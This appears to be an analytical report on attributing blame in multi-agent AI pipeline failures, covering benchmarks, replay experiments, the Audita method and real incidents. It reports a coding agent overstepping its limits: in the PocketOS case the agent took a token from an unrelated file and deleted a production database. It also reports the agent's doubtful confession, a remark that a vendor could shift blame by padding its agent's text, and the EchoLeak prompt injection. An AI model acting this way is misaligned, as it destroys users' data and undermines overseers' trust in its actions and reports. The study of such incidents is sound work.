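A benchmark called Aegis, which has nothing to do with the logging program of the same name, does allow several culprits, and the task is to name all the faulty agents. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of 600 conversations. One of the usual scores gives partial credit. It combines precision P (the share of blamed agents that were faulty) with recall R (the share of faulty agents that the method blamed):

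F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on this measure, and a rule that blames every agent scored 49.2%. That rule would happen to be right about the cancelled order, where all three vendors' agents failed. On Aegis, the rule named exactly the right set of agents only 1.5% of the time.

Sometimes no agent is to blame. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of a tool-using agent for a test, then excluded 12 because nothing the agent did had caused the failure. A method that always names an agent would be wrong in every such run, and benchmarks that leave these runs out don't penalize it for that. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) discusses MAST, a list of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, based on more than 1,600 traces, and reports that coordination breakdowns and system design flaws did as much harm as errors by individual models.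 If the integrator's design was the problem, the responsible company may not appear in the trace.

Deciding whether an agent was at fault may be easier than deciding which one was. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorted failed software tasks into agent errors and defects in the task itself. Their agreement was 0.929 on Cohen's kappa, a scale like Krippendorff's alpha, and a model that could run the code and the tests reached 0.83. An investigator could reasonably start by asking whether any agent was at fault. The result also suggests giving the model something to check as well as a transcript to read.

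### Planted errors and natural ones

Expert labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so several research groups create failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, has 12,326 failed runs made in this way:

1. Take a run in which the agents succeeded.
2. Replay it exactly up to a chosen step.
3. At that step, add an instruction to the agent's prompt that makes it commit an error.
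4. Let the agents carry on from there to a failed result.

The label is unusually reliable because the researchers know where they put the error and can compare against a run that was successful up to that point.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a program to find such errors. RecordRoute does not use a language model. It converts each step into a long list of numbers showing which words and fragments of words the step contains, with more weight on the rarer ones. It then calculates:

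score(i) = w · φ(i)

In this formula, φ(i) is the list for step i, and w is a list of learned weights, one for each word or fragment. During training, the program compares pairs of steps from the same run and adjusts the weights so that the labelled step scores higher than the others. Its verdict is the step with the highest score, which it picks in about nine milliseconds.

This simple method found the right step in 90.86% of the 6,257 text runs in Who&When Pro. On TraceElephant, whose failures occurred naturally, it found 27.06%, although Duan and colleagues had trained it afresh on other runs from TraceElephant. Other methods show a similar difference. The last three rows of the table come from AFTraj, a benchmark containing both kinds of failure, on which Xu and Gao compared several methods:

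| Method | Step accuracy, planted errors | Step accuracy, natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 91% | 27% |
| ReCast (a classifier that Jin and colleagues trained on a model's internal states) | 91% | 27–45% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 64% | 16–32% |
| Word classifier that sees one step at a time | 66% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |

Run length accounts for part of the gap. Runs from Who&When Pro have about 6 candidate steps each and those from TraceElephant about 27, so a random guess is right roughly 31% of the time on Who&When Pro and 9% on TraceElephant. The natural labels are also less certain because they depend on annotators who do not always agree, and no method can reliably match a label that a second expert would have placed elsewhere.

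The most important reason is probably that planting an error changes how the agent writes. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that looked at each step separately, so it could not compare a claim with anything earlier in the run. It found all 311 planted errors in the runs of ALFAgent, which plays text games, and 95.2% of those in the runs of a second system, smolagents. The words it weighted most heavily included "already", "so" and "now". Similarly, Duan and colleagues hid the content words from their program, and it still located 86.75% of the errors in Who&When Pro. A program that can do this without the content words is probably not checking whether the agents' statements are true.

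ALFAgent's runs had an even cruder clue, because the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning, without reading its content, found the error in 310 of the 311 runs. GPT-4.1 read the runs and found it in 58.8% of them.

A natural mistake has no such marker. If Vendor B's agent misreads a balance sheet, it will probably report the wrong figure in the same tone as a right one, and the error can be caught only by checking the figure against the balance sheet. That may explain why the two general-purpose models in the AFTraj rows, which had read the whole run up to that point, did much better on natural failures than the word classifier. The comparison is flawed, though, because all of AFTraj's coding failures were planted, while most of its natural failures came from another type of task. When Xu and Gao looked only at that type, the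 word classifier's gap shrank from 46 points to about 12, which is too small to be sure of with 68 runs.

Clues of this sort may not carry over to unfamiliar software. Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on each of the eight agent frameworks in Who&When Pro after training it on the other seven. Across all runs, it was right 49.03% of the time, slightly less often than always guessing the last step (49.38%). This comparison favors the last-step guess because more than half of the runs come from smolagents, where the last step is the planted error in 52% of runs. If each framework counts equally, RecordRoute scores 55% and the last-step guess 29%. By either measure, RecordRoute loses much of its accuracy on software it has not seen before, and agents from three competing vendors would probably be new to it.

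### Stronger models in late 2026

Frontier models have improved a good deal on natural failures since 2025. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several of them on Who&When, whose short runs average 9 steps and long runs 29:

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
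|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |

In the original tests on Who&When, the best step accuracy was 14.2%. AgenTracer, a model trained for the task, later reached 37.3% on the short runs and 20.7% on the long ones, according to Jin and colleagues. All five models in the table beat those scores without such training, so the early pessimism about language models looks dated. But the percentages in the table are all multiples of 1/63 for the short runs and 1/28 for the long ones, which suggests very small test sets. If Opus 5 was right in 23 of 28 long runs, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 64% to 92%. Who&When has also been public since 2025,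 so newer models may have seen it in training.

A small model's results in the same test are another reason for caution about agent accuracy. Gemma 4B found the right step in only 7.1% of the long runs but named the right agent in 60.7%. Presumably the same one or two agents are at fault in many of these runs, so a model can score well by naming one of them. Opus 5 clearly does more than that, but its 82.1% should be compared with a baseline of about 60% rather than zero.

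Zheng and colleagues argue that a model's internal activations contain more information about failures than its written answers do. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and it found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt on the same model. However, the classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned patterns specific to those runs, much as the classifiers did with planted errors.

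Specialised training can also make a small model competitive with a much larger one. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, repeatedly adjusted a 9-billion-parameter model and the software around it to suit each other. On TraceElephant, the adjusted model and software beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 14 points at naming the responsible agent.

### What one verdict is worth

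If the supplier's lawyers ran one of these tools on the trace and it named Vendor C, Vendor C's lawyers could object that the tool was scored on failed tasks, not harms. Most of the natural failures are research questions or software repairs that the agents got wrong. Nobody lost money, and no contract said which agent had to check what. The researchers also knew the right answer to each task, and the main TraceElephant scores come from methods that had it too. Without it, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 65.9% to 59.1%. In the cancelled order, the parties might well disagree about the right answer. Vendor B could argue that the supplier really was a bad credit risk, so flagging it was not a mistake.

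Rival vendors did not build the systems in these benchmarks either. In Who&When, for instance, all the agents ran on GPT-4o, and none belonged to a company that expected to be sued. A vendor that expected a lawsuit might have its agent word its messages carefully.

Xu and Gao found that harmless-looking text can mislead models trained to find errors in a trace. They trained two small models on the ALFAgent runs until both found at least 99.7% of the planted errors. Then they filled the empty reasoning fields after each error with ordinary remarks about the task, without changing the error itself. Accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, and every answer that changed from right to wrong identified a later step. In a pipeline, a later step may belong to another company, so a vendor could shift blame onto a competitor by having its agent write more text. General-purpose models without this training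 lost at most 9 points, which makes them the safer choice when one party controls some of the text.

The tools are better suited to making a shortlist. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, the three steps that RecordRoute ranked highest included the labelled step in 77.8% of runs, against 34.6% for three steps chosen at random. The experts who labelled MP-Bench needed about half an hour for each long run, so a good shortlist could save a lot of time across hundreds of failures. Duan and colleagues also cite work on methods that return a range of steps with a calibrated error rate, which would be better evidence than a single name because it shows how uncertain the result is.

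The lawyers might still be tempted to say that there is a 66% chance that Vendor C's agent was responsible, because the tool is right 66% of the time. That does not follow. Imagine 100 failed runs of this pipeline, each with one responsible agent, and suppose that it was Vendor C's in only 10 of them. Assume that the tool is right 66% of the time whichever agent is responsible, and that its mistakes are split evenly between the other two vendors. It will correctly name Vendor C in 6.6 runs. In the other 90 runs it will make 30.6 mistakes, and half of these, 15.3, will also name Vendor C. The chance that it is right when it names Vendor C is therefore:

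6.6 / (6.6 + 15.3) = 30%

If Vendor C's agent were responsible in 80 of the 100 runs, the same calculation would give 94%. The lawyers would need to know how often each vendor's agent is at fault in this pipeline, which the benchmarks don't measure. The manufacturer might estimate it from earlier failures, but only if someone had worked out which agent was responsible for those without relying on the tool.

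## Experiments in finding the cause by running the pipeline again

Someone who only reads the trace of the cancelled order has to apply the but-for test by predicting what would have happened if Vendor C's agent had checked the flags. An investigator with working copies of the agents can apply the test by experiment, restarting the pipeline from the middle, making the agent check the flags, and seeing whether the orchestrator still cancels the order. This method is called replay.

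### Replaying the cancelled order

A replay has five steps:

1. **Restore.** Put every agent, tool and database back in the state it was in just before the action under test.
2. **Change.** Replace that action, for example by turning Vendor A's flag into a clearance.
3. **Run onward.** Let the later agents work from the changed record.
4. **Repeat.** Language models choose their words partly at random, so run the changed version many times and count how often the harm recurs.
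5. **Compare.** Do the same number of runs from the same point with the original action in place, and compare the counts.

Suppose an investigator makes 100 runs for each change. Both flags stay as recorded unless the table says otherwise, while Vendor C's agent and the orchestrator decide afresh each time. The invented results are:

| Change | Runs in which the orchestrator cancels the order |
|---|---|
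| None | 96 |
| Vendor A's agent clears the supplier | 95 |
| Vendor B's agent clears the supplier | 96 |
| Both agents clear the supplier | 0 |
| Vendor C's agent gets the evidence and has to check it | 8 |

Removing A's flag alone changes almost nothing, because B's flag still cancels the order. The result differs by one run, well within the margin of error of about six points either way. Removing B's flag alone changes nothing, so an investigator who tested one action at a time would clear both vendors. Removing both flags prevents the cancellation every time.

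Testing actions in sets quickly increases the number of runs, because each set needs its own batch. Three suspect actions make seven possible sets, and 20 make more than a million. An investigator could test only pairs, of which 20 actions make 190, but would then miss a harm with three independent causes.

The choice of replacement matters too. Changing the review agent's "approved" to "rejected" would save the order every time, but it would show only that the orchestrator acts on the review agent's decision. Making the review agent read the evidence tests whether a check would have exposed the errors, which is the point Vendor C would dispute.

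Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, explain why the comparison in the fifth step is necessary. An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try without any help, and a wrong diagnosis will then look right. They therefore measure each correction against a placebo, which replays the agent's original action from the same point:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

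Canale and Soulis gave 13 models 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Each model could replace one action per run. The best, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points for causal repair, and there were five runs that no model could repair. When they forced a strong model to change the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so guessing the last step, which worked on some planted errors, works poorly on these runs.

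They kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and recovered from in no more than 20% of placebo runs. Business accidents may recur less often. If the pipeline would cancel this order only once in 50 runs, nearly every placebo run would avoid the cancellation, and no correction could do noticeably better.

A method without a placebo can look better than it is. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three corrections at each step and identifies the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but didn't subtract the runs that would have succeeded without a correction. It ran the changed version for only 201 of those repairs, all to computer programs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked, which is closer to reading a trace than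 to replaying it. On the programming tasks, asking the model to revise its answer repaired 80.3% of failures, against 41.2% for the targeted corrections, which suggests that a model can often repair a run without locating the mistake.

### Letting an agent decide again

An investigator may also want to know whether an agent would make the same mistake twice. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that has the unchanged agent make one decision again, then runs every later step afresh. If the outcome varies, it was not yet fixed at that point. The software can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit what the agent has read, or swap the model. In the case of the cancelled order, swapping the model behind Vendor A's and Vendor B's agents would test whether a shared defect produced both flags.

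The difficulty is that redrawing an early decision also redraws all the later ones. Suppose that the agents act in the order A, B, C. On a second try, Vendor A's agent repeats its false flag 60% of the time, Vendor B's agent repeats its own 50% of the time, and Vendor C's agent skips its check 90% of the time. The chance of a cancellation is then:

- **Starting again from A:** (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) × 0.9 = 72%
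- **Starting again from B, with A's flag as recorded:** 90%
- **Starting again from C, with both flags as recorded:** 90%

Vendor A's decision seems to matter most only because rerunning the pipeline from that point also gave the other two agents another chance. Shah therefore chooses the latest step that still has a measurable effect, called the point of commitment. With 100 runs, a cancellation rate of 90% has a margin of error from about 83% to 94%. That range excludes 100%, the result of the recorded run, so the point of commitment is Vendor C's step.

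This is useful to an engineer who wants to find the last point at which the harm could have been stopped. As a rule for assigning blame, it favours whoever acted early, whereas Who&When's definition does the opposite.

When a harm needs two failures together, Shah uses the replays to estimate each step's share as a Shapley value. One test used an artificial model in which two steps both had to go wrong. Shah's figures fit a 30% chance of each step going wrong when it is redrawn. At that rate, the harm is certain if both recorded failures are kept, 30% likely if one is kept and the other step is redrawn, and 9% likely if both steps are redrawn. Keeping a step's failure therefore adds 21 percentage points if the other step is redrawn and 70 if the other failure is kept. The step's share is the average of the two, 45.5 points. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 for the two steps.

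The arithmetic works, but Shah validated the method only on artificial models of this kind and left out tools with real side effects. A replay connected to the manufacturer's live order system could cancel another order. The investigator would need stand-in tools that return the recorded answers, but these would have no answer for any query that the changed agent did not make in the original run.

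### Editing the orchestrator's instructions

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested replay on working multi-agent systems. A language model reads the trace, guesses where the run went wrong, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. The system then runs three times from a saved checkpoint. The guess counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction without getting much further. If the agents don't follow it, the result is usually inconclusive.

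| Tasks | Re-runs that succeeded | Guess validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, as used in Who&When | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On mathematics problems in a different framework, 49% of re-runs succeeded. Many of the inconclusive results occurred because specialist agents could not carry out the new instruction. The web agent, for instance, could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDFs. Once Ma and colleagues fixed this, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

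The manufacturer controls its orchestrator, so it could try such edits without seeing any vendor's code, as long as the vendors' agents still run. Suppose the order stays in place when the instruction to Vendor C's agent includes "reject any flag without evidence". The supplier's lawyers would know that a clearer instruction was enough, but not whether Vendor C's agent should have needed it. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same run, so a successful repair does not prove that the edited step was the original mistake.

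Messages alone do not contain enough information to restore a system, so the researchers could not use the message logs published with Who&When and had to run the tasks again with checkpoints switched on. A company that wants replay evidence therefore has to build in checkpoints before a loss occurs.

### Whether the restored state is the right one

A restored system may differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, without any model making new decisions. With the settings they had reconstructed, only 42 runs reproduced the original outputs, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. Many of the mismatches were trivial, such as a different expiry time in a login message.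 When they ignored printed text, the two counts rose to 66 and 70.

Two reconstructions can match the original on all three counts and still behave differently. Liu and Lu ran the same short program in two such reconstructions. The program logged out of an account and then tried to add a playlist using an earlier login token. This worked in one reconstruction but failed in the other, where the earlier token happened to be the one that logging out had just cancelled.

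Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that even a careful check can miss errors in restoring a saved state. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Five restored copies of each state had identical hashes and always agreed with one another. Yet the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so all five copies resumed from the same wrong position. Saving that position removed every difference. The final result was the same in every run, so a test that compared only outcomes would have missed the differences.

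Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They propose a reporting standard for any claim that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history:

- **An executed change.** The investigator restores the moment before the action, alters only the part of the history that the explanation blames, and runs the same agent onward. The alternative is an estimation method that someone has already validated against such experiments.
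- **A replay certificate.** The investigator reports how often the restored system matched the original when the history stayed the same. Claims about an exact sequence of events need exact matches. Claims about frequencies need results within a margin chosen in advance, over repeated runs.

An investigator could edit the agent's history by correcting its earlier errors, inserting a new one, replacing the history with harmless text of the same length, or attributing the same words to a different source. Changing the source can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, tool or memory instead of their own reasoning. An investigator could show Vendor C's agent the two flags labelled as the orchestrator's findings, and then the same flags labelled as unverified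 outside reports. If the agent checked the flags only when they were labelled as outside reports, the orchestrator label would help explain the skipped check, and the integrator may have written that label.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp make a persuasive case for running the experiment, but few researchers meet the standard yet. They report that neither Causal Agent Replay nor DoVer comes with a measured replay certificate. They have not applied the full standard themselves either, since their snapshot test followed a fixed script with no language model.

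### How Audita reaches a verdict

Du and Chen's Audita combines replay with the sealed record of messages to identify who caused a harm. They call its three steps gate, grade and certify.

Audita's gate limits the replay to messages with a recorded path to the harm. In the version of the case where the orchestrator never opened B's late flag, the gate leaves that flag out. An ordinary replay would include it and make A's flag look harmless, as the but-for test does.

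Audita uses the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation to search for the smallest sets of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, and assigns each action a degree of responsibility. The register of duties lets it also grade omissions, such as the skipped check.

**Certify.** Audita replays every proposed cause and drops it unless the risk of harm falls by at least a chosen margin, δ. If the agents run on a hosted model that does not repeat itself exactly, Audita compares n runs with the change and n without it, and requires:

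observed fall in risk ≥ δ + 2 × √( ln(4/α) / 2n )

Here α is the accepted chance of reporting a false cause. With α at 5%, δ at 10 points and 100 runs on each side, the risk must fall by about 40 points to pass. In the invented results, removing both flags (96 points) and making Vendor C's agent check the evidence (88 points) would pass, but removing A's flag alone (1 point) would not. With only 10 runs on each side, the required fall would exceed 100 points, so no cause could pass. The formula is very conservative, and a more precise statistical test would need fewer runs.

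The final verdict has four separate findings, which follow the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. The harm here is the supplier's $600,000 loss. With some invented duties, the other three findings might be:

| Agent | Duty | Breach | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's | Match the registration number before flagging fraud | Yes, it matched only the name | 1/2 |
| Vendor B's | Apply the agreed credit formula to the latest accounts | No, it applied the formula and still misjudged the supplier | 1/2 |
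| Vendor C's | Check every flag against its evidence | Yes, it checked nothing | 1 |
| Orchestrator | Cancel the order if a flag passes review | No | 1, as a conduit |

Audita finds an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and helped to cause the harm. Vendor A's and Vendor C's agents are culpable, and Vendor B's is involved but not culpable. If Vendor B's agent had broken a rule but the orchestrator had never opened its flag, Audita would report a breach that did not contribute to the harm. A method that only names a culprit could not report either result about Vendor B's agent.

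### What Audita can guarantee

Audita clears agents that followed their duties and flags deleted evidence, provided that all influence between agents passes through the record and nobody steals a signing key. Du and Chen also prove that, under the same conditions, Audita can identify the actions other agents took to make a compliant agent decisive. This requires a declared standard for how each agent normally behaves.

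- On a system that repeats itself exactly, every reported cause has passed an exact test. On a hosted system, the chance of reporting a false cause is at most α. In both cases, Audita can still miss a real cause.

Du and Chen also tested whether attackers could get Audita to blame an innocent agent that had departed harmlessly from its usual behaviour. Audita identified the real attacker in all 330 attempts and never blamed the innocent agent.

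An auditor who has only the record can confirm that an agent did what it was required to do, but not that the audit has found everyone whose mistake caused the harm. Vendor B's agent, for example, followed its duties and still contributed to the loss.

### How well Audita performed

The main test used a team of agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults and compared methods by responsibility error, the distance between the degrees that a method reports and the correct ones:

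| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Audita, without the correct answers to the problems | 0.159 |
| Audita, with the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Replay of one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita, without its list of duties | 0.408 |
| Language model reading the trace | 0.589 |

Du and Chen had expected few of these failures to have joint causes. They report that 95–98% did, although their counts for the three batches (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91–98%. In each jointly caused failure, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator failed in a duty that would have stopped it, much as Vendor C's agent failed to stop the flags. A benchmark that lists only the solver as the cause omits the aggregator's failure.

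They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated accidents with known causes in a robot facility. Audita's error was zero on every type of accident, against averages of 0.303 to 0.343 for a language model judge and 0.452 for the Shapley value. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita assigned no blame, while the judge picked an agent every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This is a serious risk in asking a model which vendor was responsible, although the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

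Two types of accident had identical transcripts. In one, two robot commands each had enough effect to cause a collision. In the other, a lock stopped the second command from having any effect. A judge reading only the transcript has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one. Audita also had a record of the effects.

The zero error is limited evidence that Audita assigns responsibility correctly, because Du and Chen define the correct answer with the same degrees of responsibility and duties that Audita computes. They calculated the answers with a separately written program, which guards against coding mistakes but cannot show that the definition is right. Even a perfect Shapley calculation for the cancelled order would score worse on this test because it gives shares instead of degrees of responsibility, although a court dividing $600,000 needs shares.

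The list of duties also accounts for all of Audita's advantage over one-step replay in the mathematics test, since without the list both had an error of 0.408. The correct answers depend on duties too, and most findings of culpability flipped when Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty. The vendors' lawyers would probably spend more time on the list than on the replays.

None of the tests involved a real business. The agents ran on open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on the smallest model the Shapley value beat Audita (0.041 against 0.111). Du and Chen based CulpaBench on 42 records of real robot accidents, but found none with two causes that were each enough to produce the accident alone. They took that structure, which is central to the cancelled order, from legal and philosophical writing. Search time is another limit. The search took about a second with 8 candidate causes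 and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each added candidate. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about seven weeks.

### When the original model is out of reach

Audita loses its advantage when nobody can run the agents again. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for a language model given the same logs, depending on the prompt.

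Exact replay needs the same model weights, software versions and random seeds. It also needs a server that handles one replay at a time, because processing several requests together changes the order of rounding, which sometimes changes the words the model produces. Commercial providers normally process many customers' requests together. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to a hosted model and reproduced none of four replies, compared with 34 of 34 on a server they controlled. The hosted sample was tiny, and the provider may have ignored their seed. But Shah notes that hosted models vary even on their least random setting, and that some no longer offer that setting.

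Rerunning a pipeline that uses a hosted model shows an investigator how often each outcome occurs. A cancellation rate of 96% shows what the pipeline tends to do, which is good evidence about the run that harmed the supplier, but the reruns don't reproduce that run. Shah, Du and Chen all want investigators to report how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones, since a poor match suggests that the system has changed.

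How much a vendor's refusal to run its agent limits the experiments depends on the agent's place in the pipeline. The investigator can test the effect of the flags by taking them from the record and running only Vendor C's agent and the orchestrator. If Vendor A refuses, the investigator can't measure how often its agent would repeat the false flag, but can still test the flag's effect. Vendor C has the most to lose from the results, and if it refuses, the only changed run still possible is the one that removes both flags and so leaves nothing to review.

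If the provider has updated or retired the model, the investigator can try a substitute. However, *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites a result in which a stronger model's estimates of whether a step helped or hurt agreed with the weaker model's own re-runs only 66–72% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. A substitute can still provide evidence about breach. If several models on sale at the time all asked for the missing evidence, a competent review agent would probably have asked too, but that would not establish what Vendor C's agent would have done with the evidence.

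An investigator without a working copy can still trace an action to its source in the record. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses small open models in place of the one that acted. The investigator asks a specific question, such as which policy led an agent to cancel a booking or where it got the booking number. The method then measures how much each part of the history affects the small models' choice between the real action and an alternative. The full system found the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model. The system might locate the register entry behind Vendor A's fraud flag, if Vendor A hands over the history. Liu and colleagues distinguish this kind of tracing from a causal account of what happened inside the model.

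Preparation would avoid some of these problems. The manufacturer could run the replays in the first days after a loss, while the provider still serves the same model, and keep the results. Its contracts could require each vendor to preserve a working copy of its agent and run it for a neutral expert. A vendor that uses an open-weight model can also store the weights. One that rents its model can promise only to keep its own software, unless the provider agrees to keep the old version of the model available.

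## What investigations of real incidents have been able to establish

In the experiments above, researchers chose what to record before anything went wrong. Investigators of real incidents have to work with whatever records each company kept and is willing to share. In the cases below, those records ranged from a single command to hundreds of millions of transcripts.

### What an investigator needs

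Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes back from the last mistake. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- **System factors** are fixed features of the agent, such as its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, and include the tools and information the agent had, or hidden instructions on a web page.
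- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.

One failure can have a cause in each group, and the causes often come from different companies. In the cancelled order, Vendor C's agent made a cognitive error when it skipped the check. The filter that removed the evidence was a contextual factor, and any vague standing instructions would be a system factor.

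To test these explanations, an investigator needs three kinds of information. Activity logs cover every input and output, including the reasoning the model wrote before acting. System documentation covers the system's exact version and recent changes. In serious cases, the investigator may also need access to the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in the incident report and having companies keep the full logs for investigators. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally kept neither.

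Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. They could use public information to suggest a cause in each of the framework's groups, but they could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

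### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database those companies relied on. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied its model (Claude Opus 4.6), Railway hosted the database, and PocketOS deployed the agent.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It searched for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, which left Crane with a three-month-old backup.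 On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding those records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, gives the same command and the same source for the token. The two companies disagree about how much choice PocketOS had. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full authority and that Railway's software gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, some limited to one project and one environment. But he admitted that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and the easiest route gave a token more access than the work required. A copy of the set-up screen from the day PocketOS created the token would probably settle most of this.

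Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane cited Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, which supports Abdelwahab's main point. Crane could not have known this on the Saturday, when Railway still could not tell him after 30 hours whether recovery was possible.

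Nobody disputes that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours while its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

| Company | Possible contribution | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Its agent looked for a token outside the task and ran a destructive command without asking | The full trace, and which of Cursor's guardrails were switched on |
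| Anthropic | Its model chose those actions despite rules against destructive ones | Re-runs of the same model in Cursor and in other companies' software |
| Railway | Its API deleted production data immediately, and its set-up process made broad tokens the easy choice | API logs and the old set-up screen |
| PocketOS | It left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and its other backup was three months old | File history and backup settings |

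The but-for test has the opposite problem here from the one it had with the two false flags. If the loss needed four failures (the agent's deletion, a powerful token within its reach, an API with no delay, and no recent backup that Crane could restore himself), then correcting any one of them would have prevented most of the harm. All four would be but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value would give each a quarter. The calculation does not establish whose failures they were. Cursor and Anthropic could argue over the first, and Railway and PocketOS over the second and fourth. Only the missing delay is clearly one company's failure, because the API was Railway's.

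Outsiders have assigned the roles differently. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production code. Crane says no one made that decision, because the agent found a token that PocketOS believed could only manage domains. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Anthropic as the developer and both Cursor and Crane as deployers, which does not clearly distinguish selling an agent from using one.

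Railway's record of the command could not by itself have resolved any of this. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the request as it would one from an engineer's script. The token identified PocketOS's account, so if Crane had not known that an agent was running, the log would have suggested that someone on his staff had sent the command.

### The agent's written confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had wanted to fix the mismatched credentials, had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and had not checked. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented the reply as the agent's admission "on the record, in writing".

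The agent's own explanation of the deletion is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model explains its actions by producing new text from the conversation so far, which in this case already included the deletion and an upset customer asking for an explanation. The answer may be right, but it may also be what any reader would infer from the same conversation.

Parts of the confession are easy to check. If the agent did not read Railway's documentation, the trace will contain no request for it. The agent's claim that it broke a rule against destructive commands already looks doubtful. The rule it quoted covers destructive *git* commands, which alter a code repository, and deleting a database volume through Railway's API is not one of them. Cursor's lawyers could argue that the agent confessed to breaking a rule that did not apply.

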